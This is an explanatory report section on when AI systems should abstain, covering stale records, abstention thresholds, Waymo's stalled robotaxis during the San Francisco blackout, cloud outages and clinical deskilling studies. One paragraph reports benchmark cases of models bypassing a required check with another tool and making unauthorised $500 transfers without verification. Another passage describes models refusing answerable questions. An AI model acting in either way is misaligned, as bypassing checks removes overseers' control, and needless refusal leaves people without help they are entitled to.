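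The 2025 paper calls for more testing in smoke, dust and debris, and the team plans to let the network shift weight between sensors, for instance from a colour camera to a thermal one. Until then, if smoke hides the blood and a vision model reports no bleeding, the network will give that report the same weight as one based on a clear view. The 2026 paper warns that a small error in one input could cause a large error in the result, although the team had not seen this happen. The network also can't make up for a robot that has recorded almost nothing, though it can make up for one obscured camera. The results leave out a third scenario, a plane crash, because a hardware failure kept the robots from collecting consistent data.

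### False records that look normal

Suppose the dog's owner does state a weight of 20 kg, which the vet measured a year ago. The dog has since fallen ill and now weighs 12 kg. At 5 mg per kg, the model recommends 100 mg instead of 60 mg. Nothing is missing from the question, and 20 kg is a normal weight for a dog and matches the vet's file. A model that abstained here would also have to abstain for every dog that really weighs 20 kg.

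Bayes' rule shows why no internal check can help:

odds that a record is false after it passes = odds before × P(false record passes) / P(true record passes).

If false records pass a check as easily as true ones, passing it doesn't change the odds that a record is true. An outdated record passes most checks easily because it was once true, as the entry for the school in Minab was. Greater confidence, a better threshold or a second model with the same input doesn't change the odds either.

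An independent source can improve the chance of recognising bad input because it adds new information. For example, if a dog's recorded weight might be wrong, the owner can weigh the dog. A timestamp and a provenance record, which documents where data came from and who changed it, are less useful on their own but can show when a new measurement is worth the time.

| Check | What it can reveal | Time needed during the decision |
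|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | That a record is old, but not whether it is wrong | Almost none |
| Provenance record | That two sources go back to the same observation | Seconds if it exists, possibly days if someone has to reconstruct it |
| Independent source | That a record no longer matches the world | As long as a new observation takes |

A timestamp is most useful together with a rate of change. If 2% of the buildings in a database change their use each year, a one-year-old entry has a 98% chance of still being right, and a ten-year-old entry has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰). The timestamp has to give the date of the observation, not the date someone last reviewed or copied the file.

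When two sources agree, it matters where each got its data. If two databases are each wrong about 5% of buildings and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 0.25% of buildings. If one copied its entries from the other, both will be wrong about the same 5%, and their agreement adds no evidence that an entry is correct.

Simple software can make some of these comparisons. In the policy document example, a few lines of code could have compared the two version numbers and blocked the briefing. This would be safer than leaving the decision to the agent. In AgentAbstain, Opus 4.7 once used another tool to get around a required check, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing.

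Comparing records with a second source also causes false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are wrong, and an automatic comparison flags 8 of them, along with 5% of the correct ones. Someone then has to check about 58 records to find 8 errors. At ten minutes each, this takes almost ten hours, which is reasonable for a database that staff maintain all year but impossible just before a decision.

### When a system abstains too often

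Abstaining is safe only if someone else can decide in time. In the example with 100 patients, a model with a threshold of 90% refers 40 of them to a doctor. If each takes ten minutes and the doctor has 150 minutes, 25 patients get no decision in time. Assuming the doctor starts with the cases in which the model is least confident, the model would have been right about 20 of those 25. With a threshold of 70%, the model refers only 15 patients, and the doctor can see them all. Robotaxis that stop to ask for help have the same problem when many ask at once.

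The right threshold depends on the costs. If a wrong answer costs L and an abstention costs A, a model with probability p of being right should answer when (1 − p) × L is less than A, or

p > 1 − A/L.

If a wrong answer is 20 times as harmful as a referral to a person, the system should answer only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. If waiting for a person is half as harmful as a wrong answer, as it might be for a patient who is bleeding heavily, that threshold falls to 50%. A system that uses one threshold for both cases will answer too often in the first or refer too often in the second.

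Developers can also make a system too timid by accident. Arora and colleagues trained a small network to cross a maze or, if that seemed too hard, to walk to a safe square nearby. With a standard training method and a reward of 0.3 or more for the safe square, the network soon went there every time. Once it had stopped trying the maze, it had no successes left to learn from. With a reward of 0.1, it almost never used the safe square. The researchers' own method avoids this by maximising

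(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log P(no error).

The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, so the training keeps pushing the network back towards the maze.

Instructions can have a similar effect. When Thakur and colleagues tried a prompt from another benchmark that told models to answer only from the documents provided, the models declined many questions they could have answered.

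Models with equal overall scores can differ in how readily they abstain. In AgentAbstain, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have completed and abstained from 65.4% of those it should have abstained from, while Opus 4.7 completed 76.5% and abstained from 79.0%. Opus 4.7's balance looks better for bank transfers, which are hard to reverse and can usually wait, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's looks better for urgent tasks where people can easily undo mistakes.

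An abstention also does less harm if it includes a next step for the person. Without the dog's weight, a model can still give the dose as 5 mg per kilogram and prompt the owner to weigh the dog. Weighing the dog takes a few minutes, whereas a bare refusal might leave the owner waiting until the vet opens in the morning.

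## The San Francisco blackout: robotaxis that needed help at the same time

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had hundreds of driverless cars in the affected area. The cars could cross dark junctions on their own, but they sometimes stopped first to request confirmation from a remote worker. When too many requests came in at once, the workers fell behind, and cars waited in junctions and traffic lanes, where one blocked an ambulance.

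Asking for confirmation is a form of abstention, and it only works if someone answers in time. During the blackout, the cars' sensors still worked and the cars could usually detect that the signals were dark, but there weren't enough people available to help them.

### What happened that evening

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid robotaxi rides, Waymo (2026) wrote that it detected the first dark traffic signals around noon and that its cars coped well for several hours. At about 3 p.m. it began calling some cars back because its own buildings had lost power. Requests for confirmation rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

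*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on 13 February, gives the city's account of the blackout. The agency wrote it with the police, fire and emergency management departments. The filing also repeats the main figures Waymo had disclosed two weeks earlier.

| Figure | What it counts | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars that drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. | Waymo |
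| 1,593 | Stops of two minutes or more by those cars | Waymo |
| 96% | Share of those stops after which the car drove on by itself | Waymo |
| More than 7,000 | Dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed that day | Waymo |
| 42 | Reported incidents involving driverless cars, 2 p.m. to midnight (6 a week earlier) | City |
| 31 | Calls from emergency dispatchers to Waymo's hotline, about 3 to 8 p.m. | City |

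Some accounts mistook the 1,593 stops for the number of cars that stopped. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mentions more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the county's transportation authority reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis (SFCTA, 2026). But only 829 robotaxis were in the area, so each stopped about 1.9 times on average. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) correctly reports nearly 1,600 stoppages.

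The number of stops is a rough measure of the trouble. Waymo says the count includes stops in ordinary congestion, and that only a review of each case could show whether the car needed help. A three-minute stop also counts the same as an hour-long one, and Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted.

The figure of more than 7,000 dark signals comes from *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post Waymo published three days after the blackout. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop, so the cars handled most dark signals well. But a few hundred failures in a few hours can still do a lot of harm if they block the same streets.

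The clearest harm was to the emergency services. A disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. Staff called the company at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. At the substation fire, firefighters had to move a third Waymo before more units could get in. The dispatchers' 31 hotline calls, one of which lasted 53 minutes, took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold.

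According to the SFMTA filing, the stalled cars' wider effects on the city are difficult to separate from those of the outage. Emergency dispatchers received 3,978 calls that day instead of the usual 2,785, but most had nothing to do with driverless cars. The rise from 6 incidents to 42 is also hard to attribute to the cars alone, because the earlier Saturday had no blackout. The 42 are probably an undercount, though, because staff were too busy to write everything down, and transit controllers remembered more blocked buses and trams than the seven in the records.

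### What the remote workers do

When a traffic light is out, a Waymo is supposed to treat the intersection as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. If the software's confidence is low, the car sends a remote worker a request to check whether it is safe and appropriate to go, and waits for the answer.

The workers advise the cars but do not drive them. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), nobody watches a car continuously, and the car's software can reject the advice. A signal typically takes 0.15 seconds to reach a worker in the United States and 0.25 seconds to reach one abroad. In San Francisco, cars were waiting for a worker to become free, and these signal delays are far too small to explain what happened.

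Waymo said that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one worker for every 43 cars. KQED reported that the company "employs 70 remote operators", but 70 is the number on duty at once, not the total employed. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock would take 294 employees if each worked 40 hours a week. The 70 cover every city where Waymo operates and include the team that deals with collisions and emergency services. The figure dates from two months after the blackout, so it doesn't show how many people were on duty that evening.

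About half of the workers are in Arizona and Michigan and half are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). They have limited control over the cars. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some US staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles (3 km) per hour, but Waymo said this had only happened in training.

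*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo and six other companies all refused to disclose how often their cars request help.

### How the queue grows

When requests arrive faster than all the workers together can answer them,

growth of the backlog per minute = requests per minute − answers per minute.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 800 cars are on the road and ten workers can help them. Each answer takes 30 seconds, so together the workers can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal evening, each car asks for help once every 80 minutes on average, for unrelated reasons such as a badly parked van or a fallen branch. The workers then receive 10 requests a minute, half of what they can handle.

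This number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2. More than 20 requests arrive in only about one minute out of 600, and the workers usually catch up almost immediately. Ten workers are plenty for 800 cars as long as the requests are independent.

If the signals go dark and each moving car requests help once every 20 minutes, the workers receive 40 requests a minute and can still answer only 20, so the backlog starts to grow by 20 a minute. After five minutes, nearly 90 cars are waiting.

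The growth then slows, because a waiting car sends no new requests. It stops when 400 cars are waiting, since the 400 still moving send 20 requests a minute, as many as the workers can answer. Half the fleet is now standing still, and a car that asks for help waits 20 minutes for it, even though no car has broken down and the workers are as quick as before.

Calling in more staff helps, but slowly. If ten more workers log in after half an hour, about 310 cars are waiting by then, and the queue takes another 14 minutes to shrink by half. Halving the number of requests at the start would have prevented nearly all of the backlog.

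A larger fleet can make the problem worse, even though it makes normal evenings easier. With 8,000 cars, the workers would normally receive 100 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of only 10, because random variations in independent requests partly cancel out. To keep the same safety margin as before, the company would need to handle about 132 requests a minute. That takes 66 workers, fewer than the 100 it would have if staffing grew in proportion to the fleet. But when a blackout affects the whole fleet, the requests rise together. The cars would start by sending 400 requests a minute, and two-thirds of the cars would end up waiting, compared with half in the smaller fleet.

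A company that sets its staffing by normal demand could therefore become more fragile as it grows, with no sign of trouble until the first large outage. This fits Waymo's account that it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked well enough in smaller outages.

Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor handling of the queue of requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of workers alone. Some robotaxis were blocking others, and if a worker answers a blocked car before the one in front of it, the blocked car still can't move. Waymo has not published enough data to test this explanation.

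The order in which workers answer requests also affects everyone else on the road. If they answer in order of arrival, a car blocking an ambulance waits 20 minutes in the example. Moving it to the front of the queue would delay the other cars by about three seconds each. But the workers have to know that the ambulance is there, and on 20 December the people who could have told them were on hold.

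The hotline should have been the fallback for a car that got no answer from a remote worker. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the city that the surge in requests had delayed its hotline too, so the two services seem to have depended on some of the same people or systems.

### Why a safe stop can be unsafe for a city

A driverless car that can't continue its trip should reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over to the side of the road. Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard definition needs a minimum requirement, because a car that simply halts in a live traffic lane should not qualify. In his view, a system that pauses there when a human driver would not arguably belongs in level 3, a lower category of automation in which a person must be ready to take over. Robotaxi companies generally describe their cars as level 4, which can reach a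 safe state without human help.

Stopping is easy to defend for a single car, because a stationary car will not run anyone over and a wrong decision at a dark junction could kill someone. A quick answer from a remote worker can also be unsafe. Markey's report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

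Stopping mostly harms other people, and the harm rises steeply with the number of stopped cars. Suppose an ambulance has to pass 20 junctions, and stalled cars block 1% of the junctions in the city. If the blockages are independent, the ambulance has a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, chance of meeting at least one. If stalled cars block 10% of the junctions, the chance is 88%. Detours also stop working, because the next street is likely to have a stalled car as well. A developer who tests one car at a time would judge each stop safe.

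The city received most of its incident reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides. The cars were still on the streets because they had to park or return to a depot, and many of them presumably had to cross more dark junctions to do so.

A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 stuck cars and that first responders had moved two more, but the city's records contain at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars. They could move the cars because the cars still have a steering wheel and pedals. In another submission, SFMTA warned that cars that police and firefighters can only move by towing could do much more harm in a mass failure or an earthquake.

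### Waymo's fixes and its critics

Waymo described the blackout as a novel challenge and noted that it was severe enough for the city to advise people to stay at home. It apologised at a city hearing in March 2026. Its main fix is to send the cars the boundaries of a power cut, so that they don't have to send a request about each dark traffic signal. Waymo has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests. SFCTA lists more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

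Marking the outage shortens the queue more effectively than hiring alone, because it removes requests before anyone has to answer them. If it cut each car's requests back to one every 80 minutes, the ten workers in the example could handle the blackout like a normal evening. The drawback is that the cars lose a human check at junctions where other drivers may be behaving erratically. That may well be a good trade given more than 7,000 crossings, but Waymo has not published how often the remote workers told a car not to go, which is needed to judge how much the check was worth.

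The fix also covers only one of the events that could leave many cars needing help at the same time. An earthquake could block roads, damage mobile networks and knock out traffic lights at once, and without a network no remote worker could reach the cars. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants a backup for remote operations. Both argue that companies should have to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size.

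City officials complained that they couldn't get through to Waymo during the blackout. The company already had a warning about its hotline from an earlier emergency. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

Critics also object to how little Waymo has disclosed. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that in January the company refused to tell state regulators how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the totals three weeks later, but not the times and places of the stops. City planners would need those details to find out, for instance, whether cars tend to stall near fire stations. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives would not say how long stalled cars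 had blocked traffic or when the company would have more capacity to respond. Waymo maintains that the blackout raised no safety issue that the state's current rulemaking needs to address.

### California's 30-second rule

California had passed a law on such emergencies before the blackout, but it only took effect on 1 July 2026. State of California's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024) requires companies with driverless cars to run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and to answer within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know what the company's cars are doing and be able to immobilise a car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Each car must also have a two-way voice link with the same 30-second limit.

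Officials can also send a company an "emergency geofencing message", which marks an area for its cars to leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to pass the message on to its fleet. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads. It can't renew a permit or approve a larger operating area unless the company certifies that it meets the requirements for emergency communication and control.

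The 30-second rule is realistic if companies keep hotline staff separate from the workers who answer the cars. The dispatchers made 31 calls over five hours. One lasted 53 minutes, but together they added up to only about two and a half hours, most of it on hold. A handful of people with no other duties could probably have answered nearly every call immediately.

A company can respond quickly while its car still blocks the road. It can comply by letting a firefighter move the car, which leaves the work to the fire department. The two-minute limit applies only to sending the instruction, and a car boxed in by traffic or waiting for advice may not be able to follow it. During the blackout, the city sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. to avoid the area of the building fire. At 5:43, a Waymo was fully blocking a nearby street.

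The DMV's own rules go somewhat further. They require cars already inside a marked zone to leave, according to California DMV's April announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They also set standards for remote workers, require companies to report immobilised cars, and let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, area, speed or operation in bad weather when public safety requires it.

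### The fireworks of 4 July 2026

Three days after the law took effect, Waymo's cars stalled again. More than 100,000 people had come to San Francisco's waterfront for the Fourth of July fireworks. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours. Others stopped in traffic lanes, and shuttle buses could not get through.

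The signals were working this time and the shared cause was the crowd, so better information about power cuts could not have helped. City officials and transport advocates told CBS News (*San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*) that some cars ran out of battery in the jam and tow trucks couldn't get through the same traffic, so some removals took three to four hours. The organisers also knew the date in advance and set up a geofence, which the city could not have done for the blackout.

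Sam Gebler, the president of the local firefighters' union, described a chain reaction in which the first car in a line cannot handle a situation and the rest stop behind it. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events, including World Cup matches. Those events are relevant evidence, since failures get far more attention than events that go smoothly. But Waymo would need to show what was different on 4 July before anyone could rely on the next event going well.

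### What regulators have done since

In late July, Mayor Daniel Lurie, who had championed robotaxis, asked the state to make companies prove that their cars can cope with emergencies and large crowds before deploying them. He also wanted companies to keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes, reroute cars in real time and share live data with the city. Lurie has little power to impose these requirements himself, because the state regulates driverless cars.

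On 14 August 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's service in more of Northern and Southern California. According to the Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff had first asked Waymo how it would protect riders during operational disruptions. San Diego's public transport agency had protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, as in the San Francisco blackout. The staff rejected the protest on the grounds that safe operation on the road is a matter for the DMV.

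The DMV had approved the larger area on 21 November 2025, a month before the blackout, and the commission considered the matter outside its authority, so neither regulator addressed San Diego's question. The commission is looking at further safety and reporting rules in a separate proceeding. San Francisco has asked it to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises with local agencies to test them.

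Federal action is at an earlier stage. Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate remote assistance. According to News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026), NHTSA wrote to robotaxi developers on 8 July about cars that had driven into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances, and called the developers to meetings. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Kevin Mullin that would set national requirements for a 24-hour hotline, emergency response plans and a way to geofence emergency areas. Waymo says it supports federal standards for driverless cars and common procedures for working with first responders.

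The DMV has since shown that it will restrict Waymo when it sees an immediate danger. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the agency barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways starting 11 November 2026 because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, a danger that a single car can cause on its own.

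## Cloud outages and what people do when the AI is gone

When San Francisco lost power, Waymo's cars still had working software but too few people to help them. A cloud outage instead leaves people to work without the AI. Cloud services run in a provider's data centres, and customers reach them over a network. Amazon Web Services (AWS), one of the largest providers, had an outage of more than 14 hours in October 2025, and Iranian drones damaged three of its data centres in March 2026.

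Nobody appears to have documented a patient harmed because a clinical AI service was down. Studies conflict on whether doctors who are used to AI do worse without it. A Polish study of colonoscopies found that they did, but studies in Japan and Norway found no decline.

### What a cloud service needs in order to answer

A hospital that sends patients' data to an AI model in the cloud gets no answer if any one of several steps fails. The hospital's computer first looks up the service's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). A network then carries the request to a data centre, which needs power. Another service checks that the hospital has permission to use the model. Finally, the model, which often belongs to a different company from the data centre, calculates an answer.

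If the components fail independently, the availability of the whole chain is the product of their availabilities:

A = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ.

A component that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year (0.001 × 8,760 hours). If a system needs five such components and they fail independently, it works 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵) and is down for about 44 hours a year. If the components always failed together, the system would be down for only about 8.8 hours.

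A hospital can reduce the downtime by paying for a second service, provided that the two rarely fail together.

| Set-up, with each component available 99.9% of the time | Expected downtime per year |
|---|---|
| One component | 8.8 hours |
| Five components, all needed | 44 hours |
| Two separate chains of five, either of which is enough | 13 minutes |
| Two chains of five that share one component | 8.9 hours |

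If the two chains share one component, the downtime is about 40 times as long as when they are separate. This can easily happen without the hospital noticing, for example if two competing AI companies rent computers in the same data centre.

Yearly averages also don't show how long each outage lasts. A component that is down for 8.8 hours a year could fail for 86 seconds every day or once for a whole working day. The daily failures would hardly matter for a sepsis score that updates every fifteen minutes.

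### How an outdated check stopped part of Amazon's cloud

The outage of October 2025 began with a failure in DNS, the system that looks up the network address for a name. Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) dates its start to 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, in the company's Northern Virginia region. DynamoDB is a database that customers and many of Amazon's other services rely on. It runs on a large and changing set of machines, so software keeps updating the DNS record that directs traffic to them. One program, the Planner, writes new plans for this record. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect, and they run in separate locations so that the others can carry on if one fails.

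That night, two Enactors got in each other's way:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor then overwrote the newer plan with its old one. Its check had been correct at the time but was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up process deleted the old plan because of its age. This removed every address from the record and left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan.

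The cause was therefore stale data, as with the target database behind the Minab strike, but here the data went out of date during a single run of a program. Running backup copies of the Enactor also contributed, because one copy could overwrite another's work. A single Enactor would have avoided this, but its failure would have stopped all updates.

Engineers identified the DNS problem within 50 minutes and restored the record by 2:25 a.m., but the remaining problems took almost twelve more hours to clear. Customers of EC2, Amazon's service for renting computers, could not start new ones, though those already running were unaffected. The software that manages Amazon's physical servers has to renew a registration with each of them regularly, and it could not do so without the database. When the database came back, the software tried to renew so many registrations at once that they expired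 before it could finish, and each failed attempt went back into the queue. It made no progress, unlike in San Francisco, where the robotaxi backlog had levelled off. Amazon had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting new work and restarting parts of the system, and by 5:28 a.m. the software had registered every server.

Next, an automatic safety check made things worse. Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic across many computers, regularly test their equipment and withdraw any that seems faulty. Some new computers had not yet received their network settings, so healthy equipment failed the tests and the system withdrew it. Engineers fixed this at 9:36 a.m. by switching off the automatic withdrawal.

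According to Converge Digest, the outage disrupted over 75 Amazon services, including SageMaker, which customers use to build and run machine-learning models. *AWS Outage* (2025), from heise online, reports that the messaging app Signal was down for hours. People who phoned companies that used Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence, so a telephone hotline would have been a poor fallback for some customers.

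These accounts don't include the number of AI systems that stopped working. A model already running on a rented computer could have continued if it did not need the database, but its operator could not have added computers to handle extra demand.

Using a region far from the outage did not reliably protect customers either. For 93 minutes, customers in every AWS region could not run queries in Redshift, a data-analysis service, if they logged in with a common type of Amazon account. A defect made Redshift contact an identity service in Virginia wherever the customer was. A hospital that kept its data in Europe could therefore have been unable to analyse it. Customers whose logins were stored in Redshift itself were not affected by this defect.

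Amazon's customer support centre switched to another region as planned, but a system that supplies account information then began returning invalid responses, which locked out legitimate users. Amazon had designed the support centre to bypass that system if it did not respond, but not if its responses were invalid.

According to InfoQ (2025), the outage led engineers to debate whether customers should spread their systems over several regions or leave the public cloud. Customers who already kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, but changes travelled slowly to and from Virginia. Such a fallback keeps a service running on data that may be slightly out of date. This is usually harmless in a music app, but it could be dangerous in a hospital if a patient's latest test result is missing.

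### Drone damage in the Gulf

AWS divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres. Many customers keep copies in two zones of the same region so that a fire in one building does not stop their service. On 2 March 2026, two zones in the United Arab Emirates had no power, according to bne IntelliNews' *Amazon Web Services faces power outages in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). AWS said objects had hit one data centre and caused sparks and a fire.

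AWS soon confirmed that drone strikes were the cause. Drones directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged infrastructure there (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) says drones or missiles struck all three, but AWS's account is more detailed and probably more reliable on this point. AWS expected a long recovery because the damage was physical.

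The outage affected dozens of cloud services, according to TechRepublic's *AWS Data Centers Hit* (2026). The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reports AWS as saying that businesses, financial institutions and government bodies relied on these services. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* lists banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software among the disrupted services. It adds that the US military, which uses AWS to run the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations. The strikes clearly interrupted everyday digital services, but these reports do not establish that they interrupted any high-stakes use of AI.

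Three weeks later, on 24 March, AWS confirmed a disruption in Bahrain after drone attacks but did not specify the location or any damage, according to Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) notes that the company's public status page listed no new event that day. The latest update was from 3 March, so customers could not tell from the page whether the problem was new.

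AWS was helping customers move to its servers in other parts of the world. This can work for a business that can wait hours or days. A hospital or emergency service would need a second copy of its systems already running elsewhere, and permission to keep its data there.

### Hospitals during the CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security software company, crashed Windows computers around the world. The effects on hospitals varied widely, according to the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike technology outage causing global disruption across industries* (2024), published that day. Some hospitals noticed little or no effect, while others had to delay or cancel procedures or send patients elsewhere. Some were affected indirectly because local emergency call centres were down. Affected hospitals switched to their downtime procedures for working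 without the usual computers.

Researchers later measured the disruption by regularly probing hospitals' internet-facing systems and recording which ones stopped responding. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*, at least 759 US hospitals had some disruption, and more than a fifth of the observed outages involved services that patients use or that directly support their care.

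An ordinary software fault caused the incident, so it is not evidence of how AI models fail. It does show that one supplier's error can disable systems at hundreds of hospitals on the same day. An AI tool that runs on those systems, or that staff view on an affected computer, would stop too. The probes could detect only whether a system responded, not whether its answers were correct or whether any patient came to harm.

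A wider outage can also take away the information that staff need to work without the AI. When the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts in 2020, staff still had the patients' records, laboratory results and monitors. In the CrowdStrike failure, some hospitals may have lost that information along with the AI.

### Why harm would be hard to see

The lack of documented harm from clinical AI outages is weak evidence that the outages are harmless. If doctors notice a patient's sepsis late while an alert system is down, the hospital will probably record late treatment and may never investigate whether an alert would have helped.

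The number of missed warnings at any one hospital would also be small. In the 2021 test at the University of Michigan's hospital, the original Epic Sepsis Model flagged a sepsis patient who had not received timely antibiotics only about once every two days. An outage as long as Amazon's would therefore have cost the hospital about 0.3 such alerts on average, and staff might have noticed the patient anyway. Across 759 hospitals of the same size, the loss would be about 230 alerts, but no single hospital would see anything unusual. (Most hospitals are smaller than Michigan's, so the real number would be lower.)

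Researchers could look for such harm by comparing how quickly patients received antibiotics during an outage and on similar days without one. They would need data from many hospitals and a record of exactly when each AI system was down.

The late ambulance in San Francisco is still the clearest documented harm from an unavailable service, though the unavailable part was not the AI.

### Whether doctors find less without AI

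When an AI system is down, a person usually does the same work unaided. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied whether people do this work less well after getting used to AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen.

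Four centres in Poland introduced such software in late 2021 as part of a trial. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies without AI, and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the software. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

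Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and some other differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

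The study was observational, so it cannot show that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres then had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. They also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

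After AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI, compared with 28.4% before its introduction, although the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become worse and that AI only partly made up for it. If so, trials that compare colonoscopies with and without AI could exaggerate its benefit, because the doctors in the comparison group may have become worse too. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rates with and without AI would both have been lower even if the doctors had lost no skill.

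Two other studies did not find a decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms. The analysis included 4,712 patients, half of them examined with AI. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI was introduced improved over time, and the others did not change significantly. The doctors who improved may have done so for reasons other than the AI.

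The two groups of patients in Japan may also have differed. The doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the equally large group with it. Okumura's team argues in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that these cancers were too large for AI to make much difference, and that the gap more likely reflects unmeasured differences between the patients. This is plausible, but it would mean that matching the patients did not make the groups fully comparable.

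*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a less established measure than adenoma detection.

| Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
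|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, so a fall as large as the 31% in Poland looks unlikely for them, but a smaller one is possible. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, so that group's result is less certain.

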